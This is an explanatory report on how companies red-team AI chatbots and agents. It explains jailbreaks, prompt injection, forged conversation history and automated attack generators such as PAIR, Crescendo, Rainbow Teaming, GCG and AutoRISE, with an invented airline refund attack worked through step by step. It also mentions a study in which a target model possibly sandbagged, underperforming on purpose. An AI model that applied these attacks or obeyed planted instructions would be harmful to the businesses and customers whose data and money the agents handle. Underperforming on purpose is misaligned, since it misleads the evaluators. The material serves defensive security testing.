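# AI red-teaming programmes: automated tools, human testers and organisational maturity

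## What a company tests when it red-teams an AI application

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's authorisation, to find failures before others do. Companies now attack their own customer-facing chatbots and AI agents. An agent is an AI application that takes actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a record. Testers try to make the product reveal another customer's data, break the company's rules or spend its money, and they report what worked so that engineers can act on it. A red-teaming programme is an organisation's ongoing arrangement of people, rules, tools and decisions for this work.

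*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to play the attacker against classified systems.

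The use of the term "red teaming" for AI became widely known in August 2023, when thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference typed messages to eight large language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) to try to make them misbehave. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a commentary from a research centre at Georgetown University, relayed the objection that this resembles stress testing more than a simulated break-in. The term is still used loosely. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, participants at a workshop on AI testing generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that it had no best practices yet. A company's statement that it has red-teamed a product therefore means little to readers who don't know what the testers attacked and how.

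### An airline's support assistant

Suppose an airline puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a language model that the airline rents from an outside developer. The airline's engineers have written standing instructions for it, covering tone, fare rules and what to refuse. The assistant also has tools to read booking records, retrieve policy pages and issue refunds of up to $300 without staff involvement. A guardrail, meaning a filter or rule outside the model, screens incoming messages and outgoing replies. The model, instructions, tools and guardrail together make up the application.

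When a customer asks a question, the application's software joins several texts into one input: the airline's instructions, the conversation so far, the new message, the policy page found by search, and the booking record. The model continues that text with either a reply or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the input for the next step. Different people wrote different parts of this input, and some of those people may be hostile.

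| Failure | Where it enters | What it would look like at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: a user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids | The customer's message | The assistant writes a guide to card fraud under the airline's logo |
| Direct prompt injection: the system treats a user's text as an instruction although it should not | The customer's message | The customer's text displaces the airline's fare rules, and the assistant waives a fee |
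| Indirect prompt injection: the same, through a document, web page or tool result | The remarks field of a booking, or a partner hotel's policy page | A stranger's planted text steers the assistant while an innocent customer is using it |
| Data leak | The booking lookup, then the reply | One customer receives another's itinerary or card details |
| Unauthorised action | The refund tool | The assistant pays someone who has no claim, or pays the same person many times just below the limit |

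Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections both arrive through the user's input, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak gets the model to break its developer's rules, whereas a direct prompt injection targets the rules of the company deploying it. The developer forbids help with card fraud, for example, and has presumably tested for it. But only an airline using the model knows that a certain fare is non-refundable, so only the airline will test whether a customer can persuade its assistant to ignore that rule. The OECD's summary of the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately, along with misuse and the security of agents.

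Prompt injection is a method of attack, but an application can leak data or take unauthorised actions without it. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test on an agent similar to the airline's assistant. Researchers at Tenable, a security vendor, built a travel-booking agent, filled it with fictitious customers and card numbers, and gave it restrictive instructions. As a protection, they had its lookup tool fetch only one reservation per call. When they asked for several reservation numbers in one message, the agent called the tool several times and returned the card details for each. The tool for editing a reservation could also change the price, and the researchers used a prompt injection to cut a trip from $1,000 to $0. Tenable configured the agent itself and sells products against such risks, so the test cannot show how common these mistakes are. It does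 show that the fault can lie in the agent's permissions, in which case improving the model's behaviour would not fix it.

### How this differs from a penetration test

Companies have long paid specialists to run penetration tests, in which they try to break into computer systems through flaws in software and configuration, such as an unpatched server or a web form that passes on visitors' input unchecked. An attack that works once usually works again, and engineers can usually fix the flaw it exploits.

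An attack that works once against a language model may not work again, because a model typically picks each next fragment of text with some randomness. A chatbot might refuse a request for a refund, then grant it when the same message is sent again. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that brings in outside hackers to test its clients' systems, says in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that one attack may work once, ten times or ninety times in a hundred. A tester who tries a one-in-a-hundred attack only once will most likely record that the system passed. Testers must therefore repeat each attack to find out how often it works and under what conditions.

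The attack is also written in plain language. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this matters by comparing prompt injection with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a search box, and the database runs them. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never run the text. A language model has no such separation because it receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it marks one sentence as the airline's instruction and another as a stranger's remark. Filtering for known attack phrases helps little, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. The attacker doesn't need a programmer's training either. CSO Online reports that curious users found many of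 the best-known jailbreaks and injections.

Weaknesses in AI systems are also harder to fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, observe that many well-known ones have no known fix, while a small code change often fixes a weakness in conventional software. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixable, and he advises designers to limit the harm instead. If an attacker can steer the model, the worst case is whatever that attacker could do with direct access to its tools. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between two developers, that the model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, the airline's assistant would lose access to the refund tool whenever it reads a remark that a stranger could have written.

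Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, question whether AI is so different, pointing out that conventional software also behaves unpredictably. Their leading example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths in the 1980s. The flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are intermittent and hard to reproduce. They conclude that AI red teaming belongs inside established software testing. They are right that conventional software also varies in its behaviour, and a company gains little from a separate testing bureaucracy. But the analogy is weaker for prompt injection, which has no fix if David C is correct, whereas engineers can fix a race condition once someone has found it. Even this is a difference of degree, since Sinha and colleagues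 themselves cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers can contain but cannot generally patch.

### The model and everything around it

The developer of the rented model will have attacked it before selling access, but that work does not cover the airline's instructions, tools or booking system. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends testing both the base model with its safety filters, usually through the programming interface, and the finished application, as far as possible through the screen customers use. It also recommends testing with and without the added protections to find out what they contribute. Sherrets urges companies to test the whole application, comparing it to a car and the model to its engine.

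Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe a case that combined the two kinds of weakness. Their colleagues at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, attacked a banking chatbot before its release. They found an exposed interface that allowed SQL injection and, through it, remote control of the database server. They also noticed that anyone could edit the conversation record on its way back to the server, so they inserted false entries that looked like the system's own messages. The model relied on the forged history, departed from its instructions, and let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts. Someone who tested only the model would have had no conversation record to forge, while a conventional penetration tester might have found the editable record without seeing how a language model would respond to false entries.

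The published research suggests that few teams test for both AI and conventional security flaws. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning for conventional flaws or exploiting them. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component. Research papers are an imperfect guide to commercial practice, and the Mandiant case shows that some consultancies already combine the two. Sinha and colleagues also draw on systems theory to argue that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that a system with proper controls can be secure even if one part is not. This applies to any agent. The airline cannot make its model immune to persuasion, but it can make the payment software refuse a second refund on the same ticket, whatever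 the model requests.

### The parts of a single test

Suppose the airline's testers want to know whether a customer with no valid claim can get a refund. The target, the model or application under attack, is a copy of the assistant with invented bookings and a payment tool that moves no money. The testers need adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make the target break a rule it should follow. They can write these by hand or use an attacker model, a second language model that writes and improves them.

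A judge then decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, and some tools call it a scorer, a grader or a detector. A fixed rule works well for refunds because it can check whether the payment log contains one. It is harder to decide whether a reply was abusive or misleading, and judges make mistakes on this.

A static test sends the same attack inputs regardless of the target's answers, so it is easy to repeat and allows comparison between versions. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers or defences. For example, if the assistant refuses a refund but mentions an exception for illness, the next message claims illness. Attackers often spread an adaptive attack over several messages in one conversation, which is called a multi-turn attack. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's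 communications regulator, Ofcom, draws a similar distinction between benchmarks, which put the same predetermined prompts to every model, and red teaming, in which testers adjust their prompts as results come in. When either kind of test exposes a failure, engineers can keep it as a regression test and run it again after each change to see whether the failure has returned.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR):

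ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 12 of 400 attempts end in an improper refund, the attack success rate (ASR) is 3%. That figure depends on what the judge counts as a success, what the testers count as an attempt, and which attacks they chose. Microsoft warns readers of red-team reports against treating individual examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

### A harm without an attacker

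On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred bereavement claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights both ways for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced rate within the week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

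In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision.

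Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the ruling does not support commentators who often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy. The kind of chatbot hardly matters for a testing programme. The customer asked an honest question, so a library of adversarial prompts could have missed the fault. The airline in the invented example would catch it by asking its assistant ordinary questions about bereavement fares, in many wordings, and checking each answer against the policy page.

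OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* distinguishes "evals", which check intended behaviour, from red teaming, which tests adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. OpenAI adds that mature programmes often use both. Microsoft separates the two less sharply and advises companies to recruit ordinary users as well as people who think like attackers. Either arrangement works as long as someone is assigned to test ordinary use.

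### Four views of what a programme needs most

People who run or study these programmes disagree about where to focus their effort. Some favour automation, arguing that applications change too often, and attackers can phrase their attacks in too many ways, for people to keep up by hand. Others rely on skilled testers because, they say, finding the failures that matter requires an understanding of the product, its customers and the criminals who would exploit them. A third group would build the organisation first. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless a company tracks, ranks, repairs and rechecks what its testers find. Some also distrust the numbers altogether because, as Ofcom notes, each exercise uses its own attacks, which makes results hard to compare.

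## The case for automation and how software writes adversarial prompts

The argument for automation starts with how often applications change. The airline's engineers might revise a fare rule one week and the search settings the next, while the developer of the rented model releases updates on its own schedule. Any of these changes can bring back a failure that the testers thought was fixed. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) argue in *AUTORISE* that manual red teaming is expensive and cannot keep up with modern release cycles.

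Randomness multiplies the work. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester must try it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Suppose the airline's team tests for five kinds of failure, with ten styles of attack for each and sixty repeats. That makes 3,000 attempts, which would take a person 100 hours at two minutes each. The results then go out of date when the assistant next changes. Software can run the same attempts overnight. Repetition matters even for attacks that have already worked. When Gautam and colleagues resent prompts that had broken OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a typical prompt worked again only about 29% of the time. For o4-mini, another OpenAI model, the figure was about 43%.

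There are also too many possible inputs for anyone to list. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ different strings of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still more readable ones than a team could write. People also tend to test for the abuses they have already imagined. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into posting racist messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that one.

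All this makes a very strong case for using software to repeat attacks, but a weaker one for using it to invent them, because a program can send 3,000 prompts based on the same poor idea. The methods below differ mainly in how they generate new attacks. Tools such as PyRIT, Promptfoo and garak include many of these methods.

### The loop behind adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most adaptive attacks share:

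1. Propose: write one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score: send them to the target and have a judge rate the replies.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use the scores to change how the next candidates are written, and start again.

Adapting attacks to a defence can make them far more successful. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that protect an agent from prompt injection by marking or repeating the trusted text in its input. Stored attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while a search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

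If every early attempt at a refund fails, a judge that only checks the payment log gives them all zero, and the scores don't show which attempts came closer. Either the judge must give credit for partial progress, or an attacker model must read each reply and work out what went wrong. The search will also tend to find the judge's mistakes, because a reply wrongly marked as a successful attack scores as well as a real one. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

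The choice of method also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, from two kinds of black-box access, where the attacker sees either the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens or only the generated text. A company that rents a model through a programming interface usually sees little more than the text, which is enough for every method below except gradient search.

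### Stored prompts and prompts from a language model

In the simplest method, testers send the target a library of prompts that once worked, without revising them based on its responses. Software often transforms the prompts first, for example by translating them into a less common language, encoding them in a cipher, or placing them inside a fictional scene. These disguises can work because filters and safety training deal mostly with plain requests, while the model can still decode the disguised ones. Applying ten transformations to each of 200 prompts and sending each version five times takes 10,000 queries.

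Stored prompts go out of date, and many work on only a few models. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared several published methods on eight models from 2024. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, succeeded 87% of the time on DeepSeek's chat model, 11% on GPT-4o and 2% on Llama 3 70B. Diao and colleagues also warn that public collections may end up in the training data of later models, which makes them less useful as tests. In 2026, Gautam and colleagues sent eight published collections to GPT-5.4, and none succeeded more than 1.4% of the time, though several consist of undisguised harmful requests and were never the hardest tests available. Stored prompts remain useful as regression tests.

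A language model can write new test cases instead. Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They gave a second copy of Gopher a one-line instruction to list questions, and collected half a million. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, labelled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. They then gave the question-writing model some of the questions that had drawn offensive replies, as examples to imitate. This raised the success rate and kept about the same variety. Training the model on the successful questions gave a similar success rate but less variety. Later methods try to avoid this trade-off between success rate and variety.

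The attacker model writes about some subjects far more readily than others, which limits this method. In AutoRed, Diao and colleagues tried to widen the range by giving the attacker model a different persona for each prompt, drawn from a large collection of invented characters. They also reduced the number of queries to target models by training a verifier, a model that predicts a prompt's score from its text alone. To train it, they sent a small batch of prompts to six small models and scored each prompt by how many of the six it broke. The attacker model could then write in bulk, and the verifier sent weak drafts back for revision without querying a target.

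The 820 prompts with the verifier's top score succeeded on 82% of attempts against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was among the six small models. The next-best group managed 78% and 29%. The verifier's scores therefore carried over to unfamiliar models, although less well to the most resistant one. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) similarly reports that, for an attacker model that works with few human-written strategies, most attacks that succeed on a stand-in model also succeed on the intended target. A company can therefore test attacks cheaply on an open model first, but it still has to confirm each finding on its own application.

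### Refinement, branching and escalation

When a model refuses a request, a human attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that automates this process. An attacker model receives an objective and one of three approaches: logical argument, appeal to authority or role-play. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply meets the objective. If it does not, the prompt, reply and verdict are added to the attacker model's conversation, and it writes an improved version. The target receives each version without the earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel for three rounds each, so one objective took at most 90 queries.

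In a test of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with the open model Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. Each success took about 24 queries on average against GPT-4, and cost less than three cents against Vicuna. Those models are long superseded, but using an attacker model to refine prompts still works on agents built with much newer ones.

Most of PAIR's jailbreaks came on the first or second query, and in runs of more than fifty rounds the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. When Chao and colleagues tried the three approaches separately on Vicuna, role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes. A report that listed 88 jailbreaks might therefore describe little more than one weakness. GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacker than the open model Mixtral, and Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it.

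In each round of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variations of every prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards variations that have strayed from the objective before they use a query, and only the highest-scoring of the rest go forward. A search that keeps four prompts and writes three variations of each uses at most twelve queries a round, or sixty over five rounds. Gautam and colleagues group TAP with PAIR because both refine prompts within a fixed strategy. Branching gives a search more chances to recover from a bad guess, but selecting only by score can leave it with prompts that all descend from the same early one.

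Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, spreads the attack over a single conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for slightly more in each message while referring back to what the target has already written. If the target refuses, the attacker withdraws that message and tries a smaller step. This works because a model's earlier replies are part of its input and influence what it writes next. Perez and colleagues saw the same effect in 2022, when one offensive reply from their chatbot made others more likely later in the dialogue. Each turn uses one query, so twenty attempts at a ten-turn conversation take 200. The conversation may stall or drift from the objective, and a judge that reads only the last message can miss a violation spread over several replies that look harmless individually.

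### A refund attack over three rounds

In an invented example of refinement, an attacker model tries to get the test copy of the airline's assistant to refund a non-refundable ticket for a customer with no valid claim. An attempt scores 0 for a flat refusal, 10 only if a refund appears in the payment log, and something in between for partial progress. In each round the attacker model writes three attempts and carries the best two forward.

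| Round | What the attempt does | How the assistant responds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a refund and gives no reason | Refuses and cites the fare rule | 0 |
| 1 | Claims that a member of staff approved the refund | Asks for a reference number | 2 |
| 1 | Asks what exceptions exist | Names illness, with a medical certificate | 3 |
| 2 | Supplies an invented reference number | Finds no such record and refuses | 1 |
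| 2 | Claims illness and promises a certificate later | Opens a claim and waits for the certificate | 5 |
| 2 | Claims illness and says staff have already seen the certificate | Prepares a refund and asks for confirmation | 7 |
| 3 | Adds urgency to the illness claim | Passes the case to a member of staff | 4 |
| 3 | Sends the certificate claim with a different illness | Opens a claim and waits for the certificate | 5 |
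| 3 | Repeats the certificate claim and confirms when asked | Issues a refund of $240 | 10 |

The most useful result of the first round was information about the airline's rules, which the attacker model then exploited. The testers now rerun the winning attempt and report that it succeeds 6 times in 40 (15%). Engineers could fix this outside the model by having the payment software check for a certificate on file before paying.

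By the third round, however, every attempt is a variation on the missing certificate. None has planted text in a booking's remarks field or asked for several small refunds instead of one. If the search keeps selecting by score alone, it will probably use the rest of its budget on prompts about invented illnesses.

### Search that rewards variety

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, dealt with this by building variety into the search. They used a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. In every round, the software picks an existing prompt at random and a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose prompts are weak. An attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. If the result overlaps too much with the original, the software discards it. Otherwise the target model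 answers it, and a judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the current one.

The method adapts an older algorithm called MAP-Elites. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant, explains that MAP-Elites puts a new solution in a cell if the cell is empty or the new solution has a higher numerical score than the one already there. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a direct comparison because once a prompt gets full marks on a fixed scale, the search cannot recognise a better one. They also found that prompts from one cell helped to fill others. Versions that ignored earlier prompts, or changed them only within their own cell, did worse.

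After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now old. Ninety-two working prompts is a good result for 2,000 rounds, but the percentages cover only the prompts that survived, and the success rate over all attempts would be much lower.

The grid varies prompts only along the dimensions its designers chose. A grid of harms and styles would never produce an attack planted in a booking remark, because neither dimension describes where the attack enters. For the airline, a more useful grid would pair the route of entry (the customer's message, a booking remark or a partner's web page) with the kind of damage.

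### Gradient search and reinforcement learning

Gradient search writes attacks using a gradient, which here measures how a small change in each input would alter the probability that the model begins its reply by complying. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of about twenty tokens to a forbidden request. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens to swap. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient is only a rough guide, so GCG tests 512 altered strings and keeps the best. It runs for up to 500 steps, or about 256,000 queries.

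GCG calculates the gradient by working backwards through the model's parameters, so it needs a copy of the model, which the airline doesn't have. The airline could run GCG on an open model and try the resulting strings on its own assistant, but Chao and colleagues found that strings made for Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 4% of the time. GCG also took nearly two hours on a specialised processor, against about half a minute for PAIR. Its strings usually look like nonsense, which makes them easy to filter. A filter for improbable text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, while the rate for PAIR's readable prompts fell only from 88% to 81%. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable, although theirs succeeded 96% of the time against one defence.

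Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself. The model writes prompts and earns a reward for each based on the target's reply. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it writes more prompts like the rewarded ones. This requires access to the attacker model's parameters, but only text from the target. Perez and colleagues used this method to raise their success rate from 3.7% to over 40%. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had found one type of question that provoked offensive replies and repeated it with small changes.

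They had tried to prevent this with a penalty for straying too far from the model's original way of writing:

training loss = (1 − α) × loss for failing to provoke harm + α × penalty for straying

The collapse came at α = 0.3. At α = 0.4 the questions were more varied and provoked fewer offensive replies. Another approach rewards novelty directly:

reward = success + λ × novelty

Here novelty measures how much a prompt differs from earlier ones, and λ sets its weight in the reward. The model repeats itself if λ is too small, and earns its reward with strange prompts that fail as attacks if λ is too large. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is part of the research on generating attacks that are both varied and successful.

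Each round of training needs fresh replies from the target, so longer training takes more queries. The attacks can be very strong. Nasr and colleagues' version reached a 98% success rate against the defence their gradient attack had beaten, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to resist jailbreaks.

### Writing variety into the objective

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, state the whole task as a single optimisation problem. The search chooses a set of prompts A to

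maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ · Vⱼ(pᵢ, M(pᵢ))

subject to |A| ≤ N, D(A) ≥ δ and C(A) ≥ γ

In the first line, M(pᵢ) is the target's reply to prompt pᵢ, Vⱼ is the judge's score between 0 and 1 for failure category j, and wⱼ is that category's weight. Without the second line, fifty near-copies of a good attack would score fifty times as much as the original. N is the maximum number of prompts. D measures how much the prompts differ, and δ is the minimum difference allowed. C is the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a set threshold, and γ is the minimum share allowed. Testers who send each prompt r times can turn the size limit into a query budget B by requiring r × |A| ≤ B.

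Wei and colleagues then removed the constraints one at a time in tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Constraints | Failures found | Categories covered | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |
| No size limit | 52 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |

The row without a coverage requirement is the most useful warning for a company. The number of failures hardly fell, so a manager who saw only the total would not notice that four of the six categories were empty. The last row shows diminishing returns. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, the search found 4.7 failures per hundred prompts. Removing the limit produced five more failures but took roughly 3,700 more prompts, which lowered the rate to 1.1 per hundred. These results come from one model, and the right values of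 δ and γ will differ for an airline's assistant. The airline would also need to define its own categories, since Wei and colleagues' six include deceptive alignment (signs that a model conceals its objectives) but do not cover improper refunds.

### Searching over attack programs

In all these methods, researchers design the procedure and software varies the prompts. AutoRISE, which Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft presented in April 2026, varies the procedure too. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits a Python file that contains the entire attack program: the prompt templates, the mix of techniques, the rules for choosing a target and the order of the steps. A testing program that the agent is not allowed to change runs the file for five minutes, and three judge models from different developers vote on every reply. The agent keeps its edit if the overall score rises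 and otherwise restores the previous version. Before each edit, the agent reads which techniques failed on which targets. It also keeps notes on its hypotheses.

The score combines success with several kinds of variety:

S = 0.60 × success + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × categories covered + 0.10 × targets broken

Unlike Wei and colleagues' constraints, this formula lets the search trade diversity for success. A gain of 10 percentage points in success adds 0.06, which more than offsets a loss of 50 points in diversity.

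Gautam and colleagues tested whether rewriting the program helps by running three versions against GPT-4.1 for thirty cycles each. An agent that could change only numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate in the later cycles. One that could also add prompt templates averaged 64%, and one that was free to rewrite the whole program averaged 79%. The best cycles of the last two were almost equal, at 83% and 85%. On this one target, freedom to rewrite the program made good results more consistent but did little to raise the best result.

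They then distilled two sets of 200 prompts from longer runs. The first set, developed against four moderately resistant models, succeeded on average 40% of the time on five models that neither run had attacked, compared with 23% for the best of eight published collections. The second set, developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, succeeded 12.2% and 26.8% of the time on those two models, compared with 1.4% and 11% for the best published collection on each. This second comparison favours AutoRISE because its prompts were tested on the same models they had evolved against. On GPT-5.2, a similarly resistant model that had been one of the three judges but never a target during the search, the second set succeeded 8.5% of the time. In both comparisons, the published prompts were fixed and could not be adapted to the models being tested. The results are good evidence that a new search produces more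 effective prompts than an existing collection offers, but they don't show whether AutoRISE would beat PAIR or Rainbow Teaming running live with the same budget.

The two runs together cost $116 and took about 15 hours. The judges accounted for more than half the cost. Each jailbreak cost about 7 cents in the easier run and 29 cents in the harder one, so a company could probably afford to repeat such a search after every major release.

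Even here, the search came to rely mainly on two techniques. The nine techniques supplied at the start succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time against the two hardest models. The agent then devised two programs that worked better. One taught the model a cipher and sent requests in it, and the other put a long series of harmless examples before the harmful request. These two techniques produced 97% of the run's 258 jailbreaks. Finding two techniques that beat well-defended models is useful, but it would be wrong to report the 258 jailbreaks as separate weaknesses.

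### Separating the critic from the proposer

PAIR's attacker model works out why the last attempt failed and writes the next one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (October 2026), Kang, Rawls and colleagues tested which model should do each task. They attacked agents built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding systems. Some attacks came in the user's message and others through planted text. The judge checked the state of the simulated system afterwards, so an attack counted only if the harmful action had taken place.

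| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate critic | A separate attacker | 57.3% |
| The target, in the same session | A separate attacker | 63.2% |
| The target, in the same session | The target, in the same session | 46.2% |

All the roles in each comparison used the same model, so the differences come from what each session contained. The target's session holds its instructions, the results of its tool calls and, in some systems, its written reasoning, while a separate critic gets only a transcript. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the session of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate for attacks in the user's message fell from 42% to 25%.

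A session that can diagnose a failed attack is much worse at writing the next one. When the target also wrote the attacks, it refused on 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate attacker wrote them. Refusals don't explain the whole gap. One GPT-5.1 agent refused only 3.6% of the time, yet its success rate with attacks in the user's message fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but do not claim to know why the success rate fell.

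The telecom tests included improper refunds, a problem close to the airline's. When the attack came in the user's message, having the target explain its own failures helped on two of the three agents. With planted text it did worse on all three, and on one of them success fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. These detailed figures need caution because they rest on few cases, the table for workflow attacks opens with the same rows as the one for telecom, and the paper's checklist lists the attack budget and the number of runs as details still to be added. The overall ranking has better support, since having the target explain its failures and a separate attacker write the attacks also worked best in a smaller test on GPT-5.5.

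The airline could adopt this arrangement easily because it controls the test copy and can question it after every failed attack. A stranger who plants text in a booking cannot do this, so the airline would be testing against a better-informed attacker than it is likely to face, which is a reasonable margin of safety. It would also need to record how often its attacker model refuses to write an attack. Otherwise it could mistake a low success rate caused by those refusals for evidence that its assistant resists attacks.

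## PyRIT: Microsoft's framework for red teamers

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is free, open-source software that lets testers run many of these attacks without programming each one from scratch. Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group that attacks the company's AI products before release, began it in 2022 as a handful of one-off scripts. Microsoft already had Counterfit, an automation tool for older kinds of machine learning, but found it did not suit generative models.

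When Microsoft released PyRIT on 22 February 2024, it stressed the time saved. In an exercise on one of its Copilot assistants, the team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. The team processed prompts faster, but Microsoft did not say how many failures the exercise found or whether manual testers would have missed them. Microsoft said that PyRIT does not replace manual testing, which it still considered necessary for finding blind spots. By January 2025, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team had used PyRIT to move "from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation".

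### How a prompt passes through PyRIT

Microsoft compares PyRIT's components to Lego bricks, because testers can replace one without rebuilding the others. The airline's refund test would run like this:

1. A dataset supplies the objective, in this case an improper refund. Datasets can also hold finished prompts, or templates with a gap for the request.
2. An attack, which in PyRIT means the algorithm that runs the test, produces the first prompt. A simple attack sends the text from the dataset. PAIR has an attacker model write one.
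3. Converters change the form of the prompt, for example by translating it or turning it into an image. Testers can chain several together.
4. The target, here the test copy of the assistant, receives the converted prompt and replies.
5. A scorer judges the reply and passes its verdict back to the attack.
6. The attack stops if it has met the objective or run out of attempts. Otherwise it writes another prompt.

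PyRIT's memory component records prompts, replies and scores in a database throughout testing. It keeps each prompt both before and after conversion (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). Without the original, a tester who found a successful prompt in Morse code would have to decode it to learn what the attack had asked for. Memory also supplies the earlier messages that a multi-turn attack needs.

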